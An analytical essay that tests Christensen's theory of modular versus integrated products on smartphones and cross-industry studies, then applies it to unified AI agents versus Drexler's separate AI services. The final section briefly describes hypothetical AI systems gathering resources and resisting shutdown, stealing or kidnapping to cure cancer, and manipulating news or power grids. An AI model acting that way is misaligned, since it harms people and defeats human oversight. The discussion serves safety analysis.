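Boeing divided the 787 among suppliers while airlines still wanted a better aircraft. Apple, by contrast, designs more of the iPhone itself than it did at launch almost 20 years ago, even though the market is full of cheaper phones that combine one firm's processor with another's operating system. Christensen made several forecasts about phones before anyone knew how the market would turn out, so they are a fairer test of his theory than historical cases he chose afterwards.

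### What Christensen expected

In the 2004 talk transcribed by Asymco, Christensen said that Nokia and Motorola had long designed their own processors and operating systems. But phones now had so many features, he said, that the handset no longer limited what customers could do. He and a student had therefore forecast that handsets would become modular, and that Motorola would do best by selling its chips, and Nokia its operating system, to "a thousand Chinese assemblers".

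He was right about the assemblers. Within a few years, hundreds of small firms in Shenzhen were making phones around ready-made chips from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Chinese brands such as Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo later became some of the largest in the world. But he had expected Motorola and Nokia to become suppliers to these companies. Instead, Motorola spun off its chip business, Nokia abandoned its operating system, and Qualcomm, MediaTek and Google took on that role.

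In the same talk, he said that the BlackBerry was not yet good enough and so had to stay integrated. He also called systems based on WAP, an early standard for mobile internet access, "prematurely modular". BlackBerry stopped making phones in 2016, but the iPhone succeeded as the kind of integrated device he had in mind. However, his two forecasts soon applied to the same product. A smartphone is both a telephone, which by 2004 did more than most callers needed, and a pocket computer, which did much less than its users needed. An analyst could therefore use the theory to predict either modularity or integration, depending on which description they chose.

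His best forecast was that manufacturers would first adopt Linux in handheld devices, because they could adapt it to each one, and that it would then draw applications away from Windows as the devices improved. He said he did not know whether this was true, only that the model predicted it. Google built Android on the Linux kernel, and Android became the most widely used operating system in the world. People now use phones for much of what they once did on a PC, though Windows still dominates PCs.

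His forecasts about Apple were less accurate. In January 2006 he told *BusinessWeek* that the iPod's success would not last, because standards would emerge and music players would become modular. By June 2007, in an interview reproduced in *Clayton Christensen's Innovator's Dilemma says iPhone will fail* (2007), he expected mobile phones to displace the iPod because they played music well enough. Phones did displace it, as his theory of disruption suggested, but many of them were iPhones. The modular music players that his theory of modularity had led him to expect never overtook the iPod.

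In the same interview, Christensen expressed doubts about the iPhone. He called it a "sustaining technology relative to Nokia", meaning a better product for customers Nokia already served, and expected established phone makers to fight hard to beat it. This argument rests on the theory of disruption, not on product architecture, so its failure is not evidence against the theory of modularity. According to Stratechery, Christensen later admitted the mistake and said that the iPhone had disrupted computers. Gruber (2012) also argued that Apple had not disrupted the handset industry. Digitopoly's *Clay Christensen on the iPhone* (2012) rejected Gruber's explanation, and judged Christensen wrong about the iPhone's success but right about disruption. Calling the iPhone a disruptive computer defends the theory only by changing the comparison from phones to computers after the result was known.

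In May 2012, on a podcast with the analyst Horace Dediu, Christensen made the forecast that does test modularity. He said that the move from proprietary to modular designs "just happens over and over again". Android was growing much faster than the iPhone, and he worried that "modularity will do its work on Apple". Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple and the crisis of disruption*, counted this as Christensen's third wrong forecast about the company.

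### Most of the phones, little of the profit

Android passed half of all smartphone sales in late 2011. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 74%, down from 79% a year earlier (Sharma, 2026, *Android just had one of its worst quarters, and Apple is benefiting*). Apple had 21%, and HarmonyOS, from the Chinese company Huawei, had 5%. Most phones sold were thus modular, as Christensen expected, but Apple kept about a fifth of unit sales and most of the profit.

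| Period | Apple's share of units | Of revenue | Of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2015 | Under 20% | – | 92% |
| 2022 | 18% | 48% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 18% | 44% | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21% | 50% | – |

The 2015 estimate comes from the investment bank Canaccord Genuity, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple's Share of Smartphone Industry Profit Rises to 92%* (2015). The 2022 figures come from the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2023). Caruana (2026), in *Apple takes half of global smartphone revenue as iPhone prices climb*, reports the same firm's more recent estimates. If iPhones are 21% of phones sold and bring in half the revenue, the average iPhone sells for about 3.8 times as much as the average rival (79/21).

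Canaccord gave Samsung 15% of the industry's profit in early 2015. Together with Apple's 92%, that makes 107%, so the other makers combined must have lost an amount equal to 7% of the industry's profit. The estimates cover only companies that sell phones, leaving out what Google earns from advertising on Android and what Qualcomm earns from chips. They therefore can't be used to measure how much profit moved from phone makers to the suppliers of Android phones' software and components.

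Apple already had 20% of units in 2025, before the worst of the memory-chip shortage and 13 years after Christensen's warning. Its latest gain in unit share is much weaker evidence about architecture, because the shortage raised the cost of phones in 2026 and hurt the makers of cheap ones most. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* reports that Apple's shipments were flat in the third quarter, while Xiaomi's fell by 29%, vivo's by 33% and OPPO's by 39%.

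The shortage also reduced what most phone makers earned on each sale. Ma (2026) found in *Global Smartphone Gross Profit Tracker by Brand, Q2 2026* that every major maker except Apple had a lower gross margin than a year before. This fits Baldwin's argument about bottlenecks, since suppliers of an essential part gain power over their customers when the part becomes scarce.

### Apple brought more of the design in-house

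The first iPhone, released in 2007, used a processor that Apple bought from Samsung. Apple introduced a processor under its own name in 2010 and later designed its processors' cores and graphics itself. In 2019 it agreed to pay $1 billion for most of Intel's business in smartphone modems, which connect phones to the mobile network. Apple's first modem reached customers in the iPhone 16e in February 2025.

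Apple thus reversed Christensen's sequence while phones became much better. But it did not need to integrate at every interface, since it earned most of the industry's profit for years while using other companies' modems. It also had a commercial motive for replacing those modems, having fought Qualcomm in court over licence fees until 2019.

Apple integrated the design and left most of the manufacturing to others. TSMC makes its processors, Sony supplies camera sensors, and Foxconn and other contractors assemble the phones. Samsung integrates more of the manufacturing than Apple but less of the design. It makes memory, screens and some processors, and assembles most of its phones in its own factories, but it relies on Google's operating system and often on Qualcomm's processors. Samsung earned 12% of the industry's operating profit in 2022. Owning factories evidently did not bring it the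 profits Apple gained by designing the operating system, processor and phone together.

Samsung also ran something close to an experiment when, for several years, it sold the same Galaxy model with its own Exynos processor in some countries and a Qualcomm processor in others. Reviewers often found the Qualcomm version faster, with longer battery life. If integration improved a phone regardless of who did it, the Exynos version should have been better. Part of Apple's advantage must therefore come from the skill of its chip designers.

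Google has integrated only part of its phone business. It bought Motorola's phone company in 2012 and agreed to sell it less than two years later. Since 2021 it has designed Tensor processors for its own Pixel phones, but it still supplies Android to competing manufacturers. Huawei integrated further after American sanctions cut it off from Google's apps and from advanced chips. Its HarmonyOS operating system had 22% of the Chinese market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sharma. Like the noodle company in Nigeria, Huawei integrated because it could not rely on outside suppliers, so its success only weakly supports Christensen's main claim.

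### Phones with swappable parts

Android phones are modular in that different firms supply the operating system, the processor and the finished device, but the owner cannot replace the processor. Project Ara, which Google's Motorola subsidiary announced in 2013, was meant to let owners slide a camera, battery or processor into slots in a metal frame, and later upgrade one part and keep the rest.

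Each module needed its own shell and connectors, which took up scarce space in the phone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these take up 10 cubic centimetres and the phone cannot get bigger. If the space comes out of a 25-cubic-centimetre battery, the phone loses 40% of its battery capacity. By May 2016, Google had moved the processor, screen and battery into the frame and kept the slots for extras such as cameras and speakers. It cancelled the project that September.

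Ara never went on sale, so it shows how hard a modular phone was to engineer but not whether buyers wanted one. LG released a phone with an interchangeable lower end in 2016, but it sold poorly, and LG returned to a conventional design the next year.

Fairphone, a small Dutch company, has survived by making modular phones that are easy to repair. Owners can replace the battery, screen or camera with an ordinary screwdriver. The company sells roughly 100,000 phones a year in a market of about 1.2 billion. Its parts mostly fit only one Fairphone model, so owners do not have the free choice among suppliers that made the PC modular. Its customers care about repair and about how the company sources its materials, and will accept a phone that is slower than others at its price.

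### Why the iPhone kept its buyers

Dediu, writing on Asymco in 2010, argued that smartphones were still not good enough, so the maker had to optimize the whole device, and the processor and operating system had to adapt to it. This argument has a good physical basis. A larger camera leaves less room for the battery, and a faster processor drains the battery sooner and heats the case, so engineers can rarely improve one part without reconsidering the others.

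But Dediu also wrote that anyone who disagreed would have to believe that smartphones had reached the limit of what is technologically possible. That is the wrong test, because a phone can exceed what customers can use while engineers still know how to improve it. The prices people pay are better evidence. TechInsights' *Value Share* (2026) reports that revenue from phones costing $1,000 or more nearly doubled in a year, to $38.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Many buyers will evidently still pay for an expensive phone, although they are also paying for the brand, and rising memory costs may have pushed prices up.

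Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, offered a different explanation in 2013. He argued that the theory works for business buyers but not for consumers. A company that orders 500 PCs compares specifications and prices, and the person who signs the order will not use the machines. People who buy a phone use it themselves, and they care about qualities that specifications don't measure. The iPhone of the time had a lower screen resolution than its competitors but a touchscreen that felt better. Thompson thought that modular designs make the user's experience worse in ways nobody can measure, and that ease of use can never overshoot what consumers want, because no one switches to a worse product because the better one is too enjoyable.

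Thompson criticized what he called "low-end disruption". Christensen also used that term for steel mills and discount stores, where standard interfaces played no part, so it covers more than the claim about modular products. In Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, Thompson accepted Christensen's other kind of disruption, in which a simple product first finds new users, and faulted Lepore for confusing the two kinds.

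Thompson's own example shows that his claim about ease of use is too strong. He wrote that the Macintosh lasted because it was more pleasant to use, and that its decline began in earnest once Windows 95 was "good enough". A product cannot be too easy to use, but buyers can stop paying extra for a small difference. The distinction between businesses and consumers also doesn't explain why most consumers have bought Android phones. Price is an obvious reason. In the United States, where operators let people pay in instalments, Apple had 57% of shipments in the third quarter of 2026 (Levytam, 2026, *Apple's Share of U.S. Smartphone Shipments Rises to 57%*). Thompson would expect this share if many Android owners elsewhere would prefer an iPhone but cannot afford one.

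A third possibility is that Apple's profit comes from its control over customers who already own an iPhone. They have paid for apps, stored years of photographs and bought a watch that works only with that phone. Apple also takes a commission on many purchases through its app store, and Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari. In Apple's 2024 financial year, services brought in about $71 billion of gross profit, compared with $110 billion from all its devices. The devices still earn more, but Apple may be able to charge so much for them because its customers would find it hard to switch.

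Christensen had heard this argument in 2004, when an audience member suggested that switching costs protect an established product by moving his two lines further apart, as they had with Microsoft Office. He called it "a very good point" and replied that newcomers avoid the problem by starting with people who do not yet use such a product.

Switching costs cannot explain why people first bought the iPhone. In 2007 Apple had no existing iPhone owners to retain, and the app store did not open until the following year, so early buyers must have wanted the phone itself. Switching costs more convincingly explain why Apple kept its customers after Android phones had caught up in many respects.

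### Telling the explanations apart

AppleInsider reported in 2025 that most iPhone owners stay with Apple when they replace their phones. This is consistent with every explanation of why integration lasted in smartphones. Suppose an iPhone costs $600 more than an Android phone, and its owner values the better design at $400. The design alone wouldn't keep the owner from switching, but the owner will stay if moving apps, photographs and accessories would take $300 worth of money and trouble. A first-time buyer with the same tastes and nothing to move would choose Android.

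First-time buyers with similar incomes are more informative than loyal owners because they have no iPhone to give up. If they choose the iPhone as readily as existing owners do, its design matters more than switching costs. If switching costs explain the iPhone's success, measures that lower them should reduce Apple's share or its prices. Two changes in 2024 could help test this. The European Union began requiring Apple to allow rival app stores in March, and Apple adopted a messaging standard that works better with Android. Rival app stores alone are a weak test, because an owner who uses one still has an iPhone.

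A researcher could test Thompson's explanation by comparing the phones that employers choose for their staff with the phones those employees buy for themselves. If Thompson is right, employers should choose the iPhone much less often. To test Dediu's explanation, the researcher could measure how much more buyers pay for a few extra hours of battery life or a better camera on phones that are otherwise alike. If buyers pay almost nothing more for these improvements and still choose the iPhone, a shortfall in performance doesn't explain why they stay with it.

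### Coexistence, but in a growing tier

Christensen's theory predicts well which phones sell at which prices. *Apple holds 65% of the premium smartphone market* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple had 65% of the premium market in the first half of 2026, when premium phones made up a record 29% of sales. Apple's premium phones were therefore about 19% of all phones sold, and they were nearly everything Apple sold. Below the premium tier, almost all phones are modular. Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman deduced in 2002 that mature markets would look like this.

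However, price is an imperfect measure of how demanding a buyer is. Apple does not make a cheap phone, so its phones would appear in the premium tier even if its customers only sent messages and took snapshots. Most of the remaining 35% of premium phones run Android, so many people who will pay for the best are content with a modular design.

The case refutes Christensen's stronger claim, made in 2012, that modular designs repeatedly displace integrated ones and would do the same to Apple. Limiting the theory to business buyers, as Thompson proposed, narrows it too far, because consumers made Android the largest system in the world. The version with tiers survives, but it has trouble explaining the direction of change. As phones improve, more buyers should find a modular one adequate, and the tier in which integration has an advantage should shrink. Instead, that tier has reached a record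 size. Higher memory prices explain some of the growth, and a defender could say that people now need more from their phones. But if needs keep rising as fast as performance, modular phones will never become good enough for these buyers, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to switch.

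## Tests across many industries

The smartphone market is consistent with Christensen's theory if buyers' needs have grown as fast as the phones have improved, but case studies of single industries can't show how common that is. Studies of many industries can help, but discussions of them often mix up three claims: that products overshoot what customers need, that overshoot makes modular designs take over, and that firms with modular designs then win. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim and comes from research on disruption.

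### How often products overshoot

Christensen argued that his theory of disruption should be tested against many historical cases. Andrew King, who had earlier re-examined the disk drive industry with Tucci, did this with Baljir Baatartogtokh. Their 2015 article in MIT Sloan Management Review examined the 77 examples of disruption in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution*. They interviewed 79 experts, mentioning disruption only at the end of each interview. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) reports that 58% of the respondents were academics. The others had written books on the industry's history, analysed its finances or worked in it.

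| Element of the theory | Cases | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvement outpaced what most customers could absorb | 17 | 22% |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Established firms floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

The overshoot figure matters most for the theory of modularity, because overshoot is what makes buyers switch to modular products. If overshoot is as rare as the experts thought, integrated designs should win in most industries most of the time, and the success of modular products usually needs another explanation. However, the figure does not show what happens after overshoot, and many of the 77 cases, such as department stores and community colleges, have little or no product architecture.

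Several experts said that customers' needs grow as products improve. Local area networks, which link the computers in an office, became much faster, but customers found ways to use the extra capacity. Apple used the powerful processor in the original Macintosh to run a graphical display that beginners could understand. Another expert questioned how surgery could overshoot patients' needs, asking if that would mean "too little risk of death." In other industries, products improved too slowly. Wood products, for example, fell behind builders' requirements.

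The wording of the question probably made overshoot look rarer than it was. King and Baatartogtokh asked about "most customers", but Christensen's theory requires overshoot in only one tier of the market. An expert could truthfully answer no even if a large minority of buyers had more performance than they could use. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that agreed with Christensen. This rule favoured the theory, but it cannot have changed many results because there was about one expert per case.

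The journal published replies by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, a business school professor, objected that more than 40 earlier articles had already tested or challenged the theory, that it has more than four elements, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. His point about the experts is the strongest, since a single person's judgement decided many of the cases. Still, the experts would have to be wrong about 22 of the 60 cases where they saw no overshoot for it to have occurred in just over half of all cases. Adding elements would not help the theory, because more requirements could only reduce the number of cases that meet all of them.

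The economist Joshua Gans went further in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, calling overshoot a "side-show" because a firm can supply exactly what its customers want and still lose them to a newcomer. He would also drop the 24 cases in which established firms were not improving their products, since disruption theory is about well-managed firms. Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot is essential to the theory because it explains why established firms leave some customers to newcomers.

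Gans may be right about disruption, but the theory of modularity requires overshoot. Dropping the 24 cases also does not make overshoot common. Even if all 17 cases of overshoot are among the remaining 53, the share rises only to 32%.

The counts also allow a rough check on whether overshoot makes the rest of Christensen's story more likely. If overshoot, established firms' ability to respond, and their floundering were all unrelated, about 17 × (47/77) × (48/77) ≈ 6.5 of the 17 overshoot cases would have the other two by chance. The experts found seven cases with all four elements, so there is no sign here that overshoot made the predicted outcome more likely. But the check is weak, because Christensen and Raynor had picked every case as an example of disruption, so there are no ordinary industries for comparison.

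### Following technologies that failed as well

Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, had already objected that all of Christensen's cases were technologies that succeeded. Other technologies, such as the Iridium satellite phone, looked potentially disruptive but failed. Danneels also found no clear criteria for calling a technology disruptive. Christensen described such technologies as typically simpler and cheaper, but digital cameras cost more to buy than film cameras, and DVDs had a better picture than videocassettes from the start.

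Another of Danneels's criticisms, which applies to overshoot in general, is that Christensen's graph works best when one or two measures dominate the customer's choice, as size and capacity did for disk drives. Car buyers weigh many measures, including speed, range, fuel efficiency, safety and noise. A car can be faster than its owner will ever need and still use too much fuel, so whether it is "more than good enough" depends on which measure the analyst chooses.

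Forecasters must also estimate how fast each technology will improve, which is difficult. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt medical imaging that uses radiation. King and Baatartogtokh report that X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging instead improved so much that doctors now use ultrasound mainly for specialized purposes such as prenatal care.

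Danneels recommended following a complete set of new technologies, including the failures. Sood and Tellis (2010) came close to this in *Demystifying Disruption*, identifying all 36 technologies that firms had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. They defined a technology by its scientific principle, so all liquid-crystal monitors count as one technology. The histories of the 36 technologies add up to 1,942 years.

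For each market, Sood and Tellis chose one main measure of performance, such as a monitor's resolution. They recorded whether each new technology started out worse than the dominant one, as Christensen's disruptive technologies do. They then looked for two outcomes: the new technology overtaking the old one in performance, and a firm using the new technology overtaking the largest firm that used the old one. They estimated what made each outcome more likely with a hazard model, which in simplified form is

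ln h(t) = b(t) + a₁(newcomer) + a₂(starts worse) + a₃(small firm) + a₄(cheaper) + …

Here h(t) is roughly the chance that the outcome happens in a given year if it has not happened yet, and b(t) allows this chance to change over time. Each term in brackets is 1 if the description fits the new technology or the firm that introduced it, and 0 if not. If a₄ were 0.69, for example, a low price would double the yearly chance. Doubling it from 2% to 4% would raise the chance of the outcome within 20 years from 33% to 56%.

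Most of Christensen's predictions failed. Newcomers introduced only 47% of the technologies that started out worse, and only 12% of those technologies were cheaper than the dominant one at launch. In the model, starting out worse also made a technology less likely to unseat the leading firm. Newcomers were less likely than established firms to unseat the leader or to overtake the old technology in performance. As the theory predicted, however, a new technology that was cheaper at launch was more likely to do both.

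The percentages that Sood and Tellis report imply that only eight of the 36 technologies unseated a leading firm. These were five of the 17 that started out worse and three of the 19 that started out better. The simple counts therefore point towards Christensen's view. The opposite result depends on how the model adjusts for other factors, and eight events are too few to support much confidence in those adjustments.

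Sood and Tellis did not measure how much performance customers needed, so they could not test for overshoot directly. They found that competition for mainstream buyers stayed on the original measure of performance while performance kept improving substantially. This suggests that mainstream buyers still wanted more performance, although it doesn't show how much extra they would pay for it. The findings are also not evidence about modularity, since a liquid-crystal monitor need not be more modular than the cathode-ray monitor it replaced.

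### What predicts modularity

Testing whether overshoot causes modularity requires measuring both in the same industries over time. The main studies across industries measure modularity but not overshoot, and most of them study firms instead of products.

Schilling and Steensma (2001), in *The use of modular organizational forms*, compared 330 American manufacturing industries. They counted an industry as more modular if its firms relied more on contract manufacturers, alliances, and alternative work arrangements such as temporary employment. According to Cheng (2005), in *Drivers of Organizational Modularity in Supply Chains*, they found more modular organization in industries where inputs and customers' demands, taken together, were more varied. This fits Baldwin and Clark's reasoning, because the freedom to recombine parts is worth more when there are more useful combinations.

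Another study of American manufacturing, by Cheng, separated variety in supply from variety in demand. Variety in supply was among the factors associated with more modular organization, but variety in demand was not. Industries whose suppliers or customers were concentrated in a few firms tended to be less modular. These results fit Langlois's view that specialization needs enough suppliers better than they fit Christensen's emphasis on what buyers want. Christensen could still argue that overshoot encourages both variety and modularity, and neither study can rule this out.

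More importantly, these measures may not reflect the product's design at all. If a factory hired temporary workers to build Ulrich's integrated trailer, the factory would count as more modular even though the trailer had not changed. Research described in Organizations and Markets' *Empirical Work on Modularity* (2006) found that modular products make it easier for a firm to reorganize before they lead it to outsource work. A firm can therefore have modular products for some time before it relies more on outside suppliers. Fixson and Park's study of bicycles and Argyres and Bigelow's study of early cars follow products more closely, but each covers only one industry.

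Evidence on whether uncertain technology leads firms to integrate is also mixed. Wolter and Veloso (2008), in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure*, review a study in which carmakers facing rapid technical change bought parts from outside when there were many suppliers. In another, makers of notebook computers brought the development of innovative displays in-house. Wolter and Veloso argue that researchers have treated innovation too simply, and that its effect on integration depends on whether it changes the parts, the links between them, or both. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that an industry's overall rate of change is a poor predictor of whether its firms will integrate.

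*Breaking Mirror for the Customers* (Leo 2022) is the most direct test of Christensen's claim about demanding customers. Leo studied 173 firms that assemble computer systems for uses ranging from offices to aircraft. All of them built on the same standard, Intel's x86 architecture, and could buy ready-made versions of nearly every component. Firms whose customers demanded higher performance or reliability were more likely to depart from ready-made components.

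Leo's explanation is that components can meet every standard and still work poorly together. Engineers can improve a server for a busy website by adjusting its network and database settings to suit each other, without changing any interface. But they need to know how the components work inside, which is easier if their firm develops some of them.

Because the basic architecture was the same everywhere, differences between products cannot easily explain the result. The result supports the view that integrated firms do best with demanding customers, but it is weaker evidence about integrated designs, since these firms kept the modular standard. Leo also describes how Sun Microsystems, which once dominated high-end workstations with its own processor and operating system, lost that market to cheaper machines built on Intel's architecture and Microsoft's Windows. Leo's data come from one point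 in time, so they cannot show whether the firms would rely more on ready-made components once their customers had more performance than they needed.

### Whether modular firms win

There is even less evidence on whether firms do better after they adopt modular designs. In a thesis that uses surveys to study how modular products affect manufacturers' performance, Boer notes that early research proposed benefits without saying whether they hold everywhere or only in some circumstances. A clear link between modularity and performance would still be hard to interpret, because well-run firms may be better at both designing modular products and making money. The link also would not show that modular firms do better because their products exceed what customers need.

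Kapoor (2013), in *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization*, used detailed firm-level data to study why many integrated chip makers survived as specialists multiplied. The survivors put more effort into innovations that required changes in several parts of a system at once, and they also traded with specialists at several stages of production. Christensen would expect integration to help with such innovations, but Kapoor's explanation does not depend on whether chips fall short of customers' needs. It suggests that an integrated firm can offset the disadvantages of integration even when specialists are available.

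The growth of the specialists may have had little to do with overshoot either. Kuan and West (2021), in *Interfaces Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, link the separation of chip design from manufacturing to the development of interfaces and public funding of research. If they are right, a government can help create a modular industry by paying for research that no single firm would fund, whether or not buyers are satisfied with existing products.

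Specialists do not always keep their gains. *Vertical Specialization and Industry Structure in High Technology Industries* (2004) compares chemicals, computers and semiconductors. Computer and semiconductor firms had become much more specialized over the previous ten years, while chemical firms were bringing stages of production back together after decades of specialization. Christensen's theory could account for this reintegration if chemical products had begun to fall short of what customers needed, but the reintegration alone does not show that they had.

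## Unified AI agents or separate AI services: what the theory predicts

Christensen's theory supports only a conditional forecast about AI, because researchers have not yet tested across many industries whether performance beyond what customers need causes modular designs to take over. One possible design is a unified agent, a single AI system that plans and carries out many kinds of tasks itself and keeps its own context and aims. The alternative is a set of composable services, separate AI systems that each do a limited task and that people or programs combine for larger work.

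The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the best-known case for separate services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that these services could together do everything people expected of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

### Drexler's model

A service in this model performs a task of limited scope and duration. Drexler's main example is translation. Translating a text well may take broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but the job ends when the text is translated. More knowledge would improve the translation without giving the system any reason to plan beyond that job.

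The model becomes comprehensive because developing new services is itself a service. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service would work out what the hospital needs and ask about anything unclear. Others would suggest designs, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. A pool of services that can always add a missing one would be as general as any single agent. Some services could also speed up AI research by improving the tools for building others, without any system having to rewrite itself.

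Drexler concluded that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide, because buyers want the car driven or the theorem proved and have no practical reason to care whether a general agent did it. He expected scientific curiosity to sustain interest in building such agents, but thought economic and military competition did not require them.

The agent Drexler had in mind was a single opaque system that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world. An assistant that handles someone's email, accounts and travel without changing its own design is a less extreme unified agent, and Drexler's argument against self-modification does not apply to it. His model also includes agents, as long as their tasks are bounded.

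Drexler argued from the division of labour rather than from surplus performance. He pointed out that a company gains little by merging the daily work of its chemists with that of its customer relations staff. This reasoning is closer to Baldwin and Clark's than to Christensen's, and it favours separate services from the start.

### Why the choice matters for safety

An AI system with an open-ended goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve almost anything. Drexler discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler would instead have separate systems model biology, develop techniques and run experiments, while people allocated the money and regulators kept their usual role. A system optimized for one of these tasks would waste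 effort if it planned anything else.

Dividing the work also lets people inspect results between steps. In Drexler's outline of an engineering service, one system discusses with a customer what to build. A second turns the informal description into technical requirements, and a third proposes, simulates and scores designs. Engineers can correct the requirements before the third system generates any designs, and they can test the simulator separately. They can also use independent systems to look for faults.

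Peter McCluskey, quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?* by the economist Robin Hanson, thought that having people check each subtask might delay a cancer cure by hours or months compared with using a unified agent.

Calling a system a service does not make it safe, either. Drexler warned that a system with internet access and the task of increasing an account balance might manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He also wrote that services could interact in ways that resemble a dangerous agent, and that no clear line separates services from such agents.

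### Deriving the prediction

To apply Christensen's theory, an analyst must name a buyer, a measure of performance and an interface. Suppose the buyer is an insurance company that uses AI to handle claims. It measures performance by the share of claims the AI settles correctly without human correction. The interface is the handover between services, such as when a document-reading service passes a case file to a damage-estimating one.

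A unified agent can draw on everything it has read about an insurance claim, while a separate service has only what the previous one passed on. If the first service omits a customer's odd remark because the remark is unrelated to the damage, a later fraud check will miss it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step has a 1% chance of error, each handover between services has a 1% chance of losing something important, and one mistake spoils the result. A single agent has no handovers, so it completes a job of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. Separate services need n − 1 handovers, so they succeed with probability 0.99ⁿ × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The last two rows of the table show the results when both error rates fall to 0.1%.

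| Job | Error rate per step and handover | Unified agent succeeds | Services succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken windscreen, 4 steps | 1% | 96% | 93% |
| Disputed accident, 40 steps | 1% | 67% | 45% |
| Disputed accident, 40 steps | 0.1% | 96% | 92% |
| Factory fire, 400 steps | 0.1% | 67% | 45% |

If the insurer needs a success rate of 90%, both designs are good enough for windscreen claims from the start, so it can choose services because they are cheaper or because it can replace one supplier without disturbing the rest. Neither design is good enough for disputed accidents at first, so the insurer prefers the agent, which fails less often. Once errors have fallen, services can handle disputed accidents too, and the agent's advantage matters only for cases like the factory fire.

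The theory predicts that unified agents will lead on the hardest work and separate services will take over routine work. As the technology improves, services should take over harder work too. If buyers' needs suddenly grow, unified agents should regain some of that work.

The upward movement depends on better handovers as well as better models. If errors within steps fell to 0.1% but handovers still failed 1% of the time, services would complete 65% of the disputed accidents and the agent 96%, widening the gap from 22 percentage points to 31. However, the example leaves out the possibility that specialist services make fewer errors, and that a separate checking service may catch some of those that remain.

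Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected nearly the opposite order. In a passage Hanson quotes, Shah agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it, citing the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system together on its final result without specifying what passes between its parts.

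Shah's view suggests that developers will first tackle a difficult new task by combining existing services, because they lack the examples or computing power to train one system for it. Once the task becomes routine, a single unified system will replace the combination. To compare the two predictions, researchers could record which design first succeeds at a new kind of task and which one handles most of that work several years later.

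### A network, an agent and a company

Part of the disagreement arises because "unified" can describe a trained network, an agent or a company, and each can be integrated without the others.

| What is integrated | Meaning | Example without the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One trained model does the whole job | Several firms use the same model to run separate translation and coding services |
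| Agent | One system keeps its context and aims throughout a job | A system plans a project using models from several firms |
| Company | One firm makes everything it sells | A firm trains a separate model for each of its narrow services |

Drexler had expected specialized networks to provide specialized services. In his review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he acknowledged that large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, had turned out differently, because a single one can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that combining so many abilities in one agent would be needlessly complex, and he conceded that these models weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively. He still thought the services model fitted, because developers can adapt a general network to a narrow role through further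 training or instructions.

An agent can be unified even if it is made of several networks. A self-driving car, for example, may use one network to recognize objects and another to plan its route, but both help the car reach the same destination.

Separate firms can also sell agents as modules. A retailer might hire a purchasing agent from one firm and a bookkeeping agent from another, and have them exchange orders in a standard format. The retailer could replace either one, so this industry would be modular. Yet each agent would still make its own plans and keep its own records, and the purchasing agent might have a goal as open-ended as reducing costs. A modular industry could therefore still contain agents and lack the safety advantages Drexler hoped for.

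Christensen's claim about designs applies to both networks and agents, though one may end up integrated and the other modular, while his claim about firms applies to companies. The insurance example is about agents and Shah's evidence from end-to-end training is about networks, so both could be right if insurers end up buying narrow services that all run on one general network.

### Tasks that do not divide

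In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubted that people could divide up the most difficult work. He used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from reading and several conversations with Drexler and which he kept revising. It is hard to say what a service for understanding ideas should pass to a service for writing essays.

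Ngo accepted that a very capable AI might contain modules, but he objected to requiring that people specify or even understand the boundaries between them, because he thought boundaries learned in training would work much better. If he is right, such systems fail Christensen's first condition for a workable interface, which is that people on both sides know which attributes matter.

In his report, Drexler argued for separate services partly because a system trained on only one task misses things it could learn elsewhere. A car that learns only from roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A separate service that predicts how people behave could learn from both places and help the car. He also cited a translation system in which a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which had become specialized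 during training.

The translation system is good evidence that dividing labour helps, even within a task that looks indivisible. But nobody decided what each network would specialize in, so the system supports Ngo's point about boundaries at least as well as Drexler's point about specialization.

Ngo also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so it would be more efficient to merge services that need similar abilities. The success of large language models supports combining abilities in one network, but it does not settle whether services should be merged into one agent, since the same network can fill many bounded roles.

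### Agents assembled from services

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked what would stop someone from assembling an agent out of AI services as soon as they became available. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. A person who wanted power might build such an agent even if it were no better at ordinary work than the separate services.

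This matters because Drexler hoped responsible people would have time to use advanced services to prepare defences before dangerous agents appeared. Dai saw no reason to expect such a delay.

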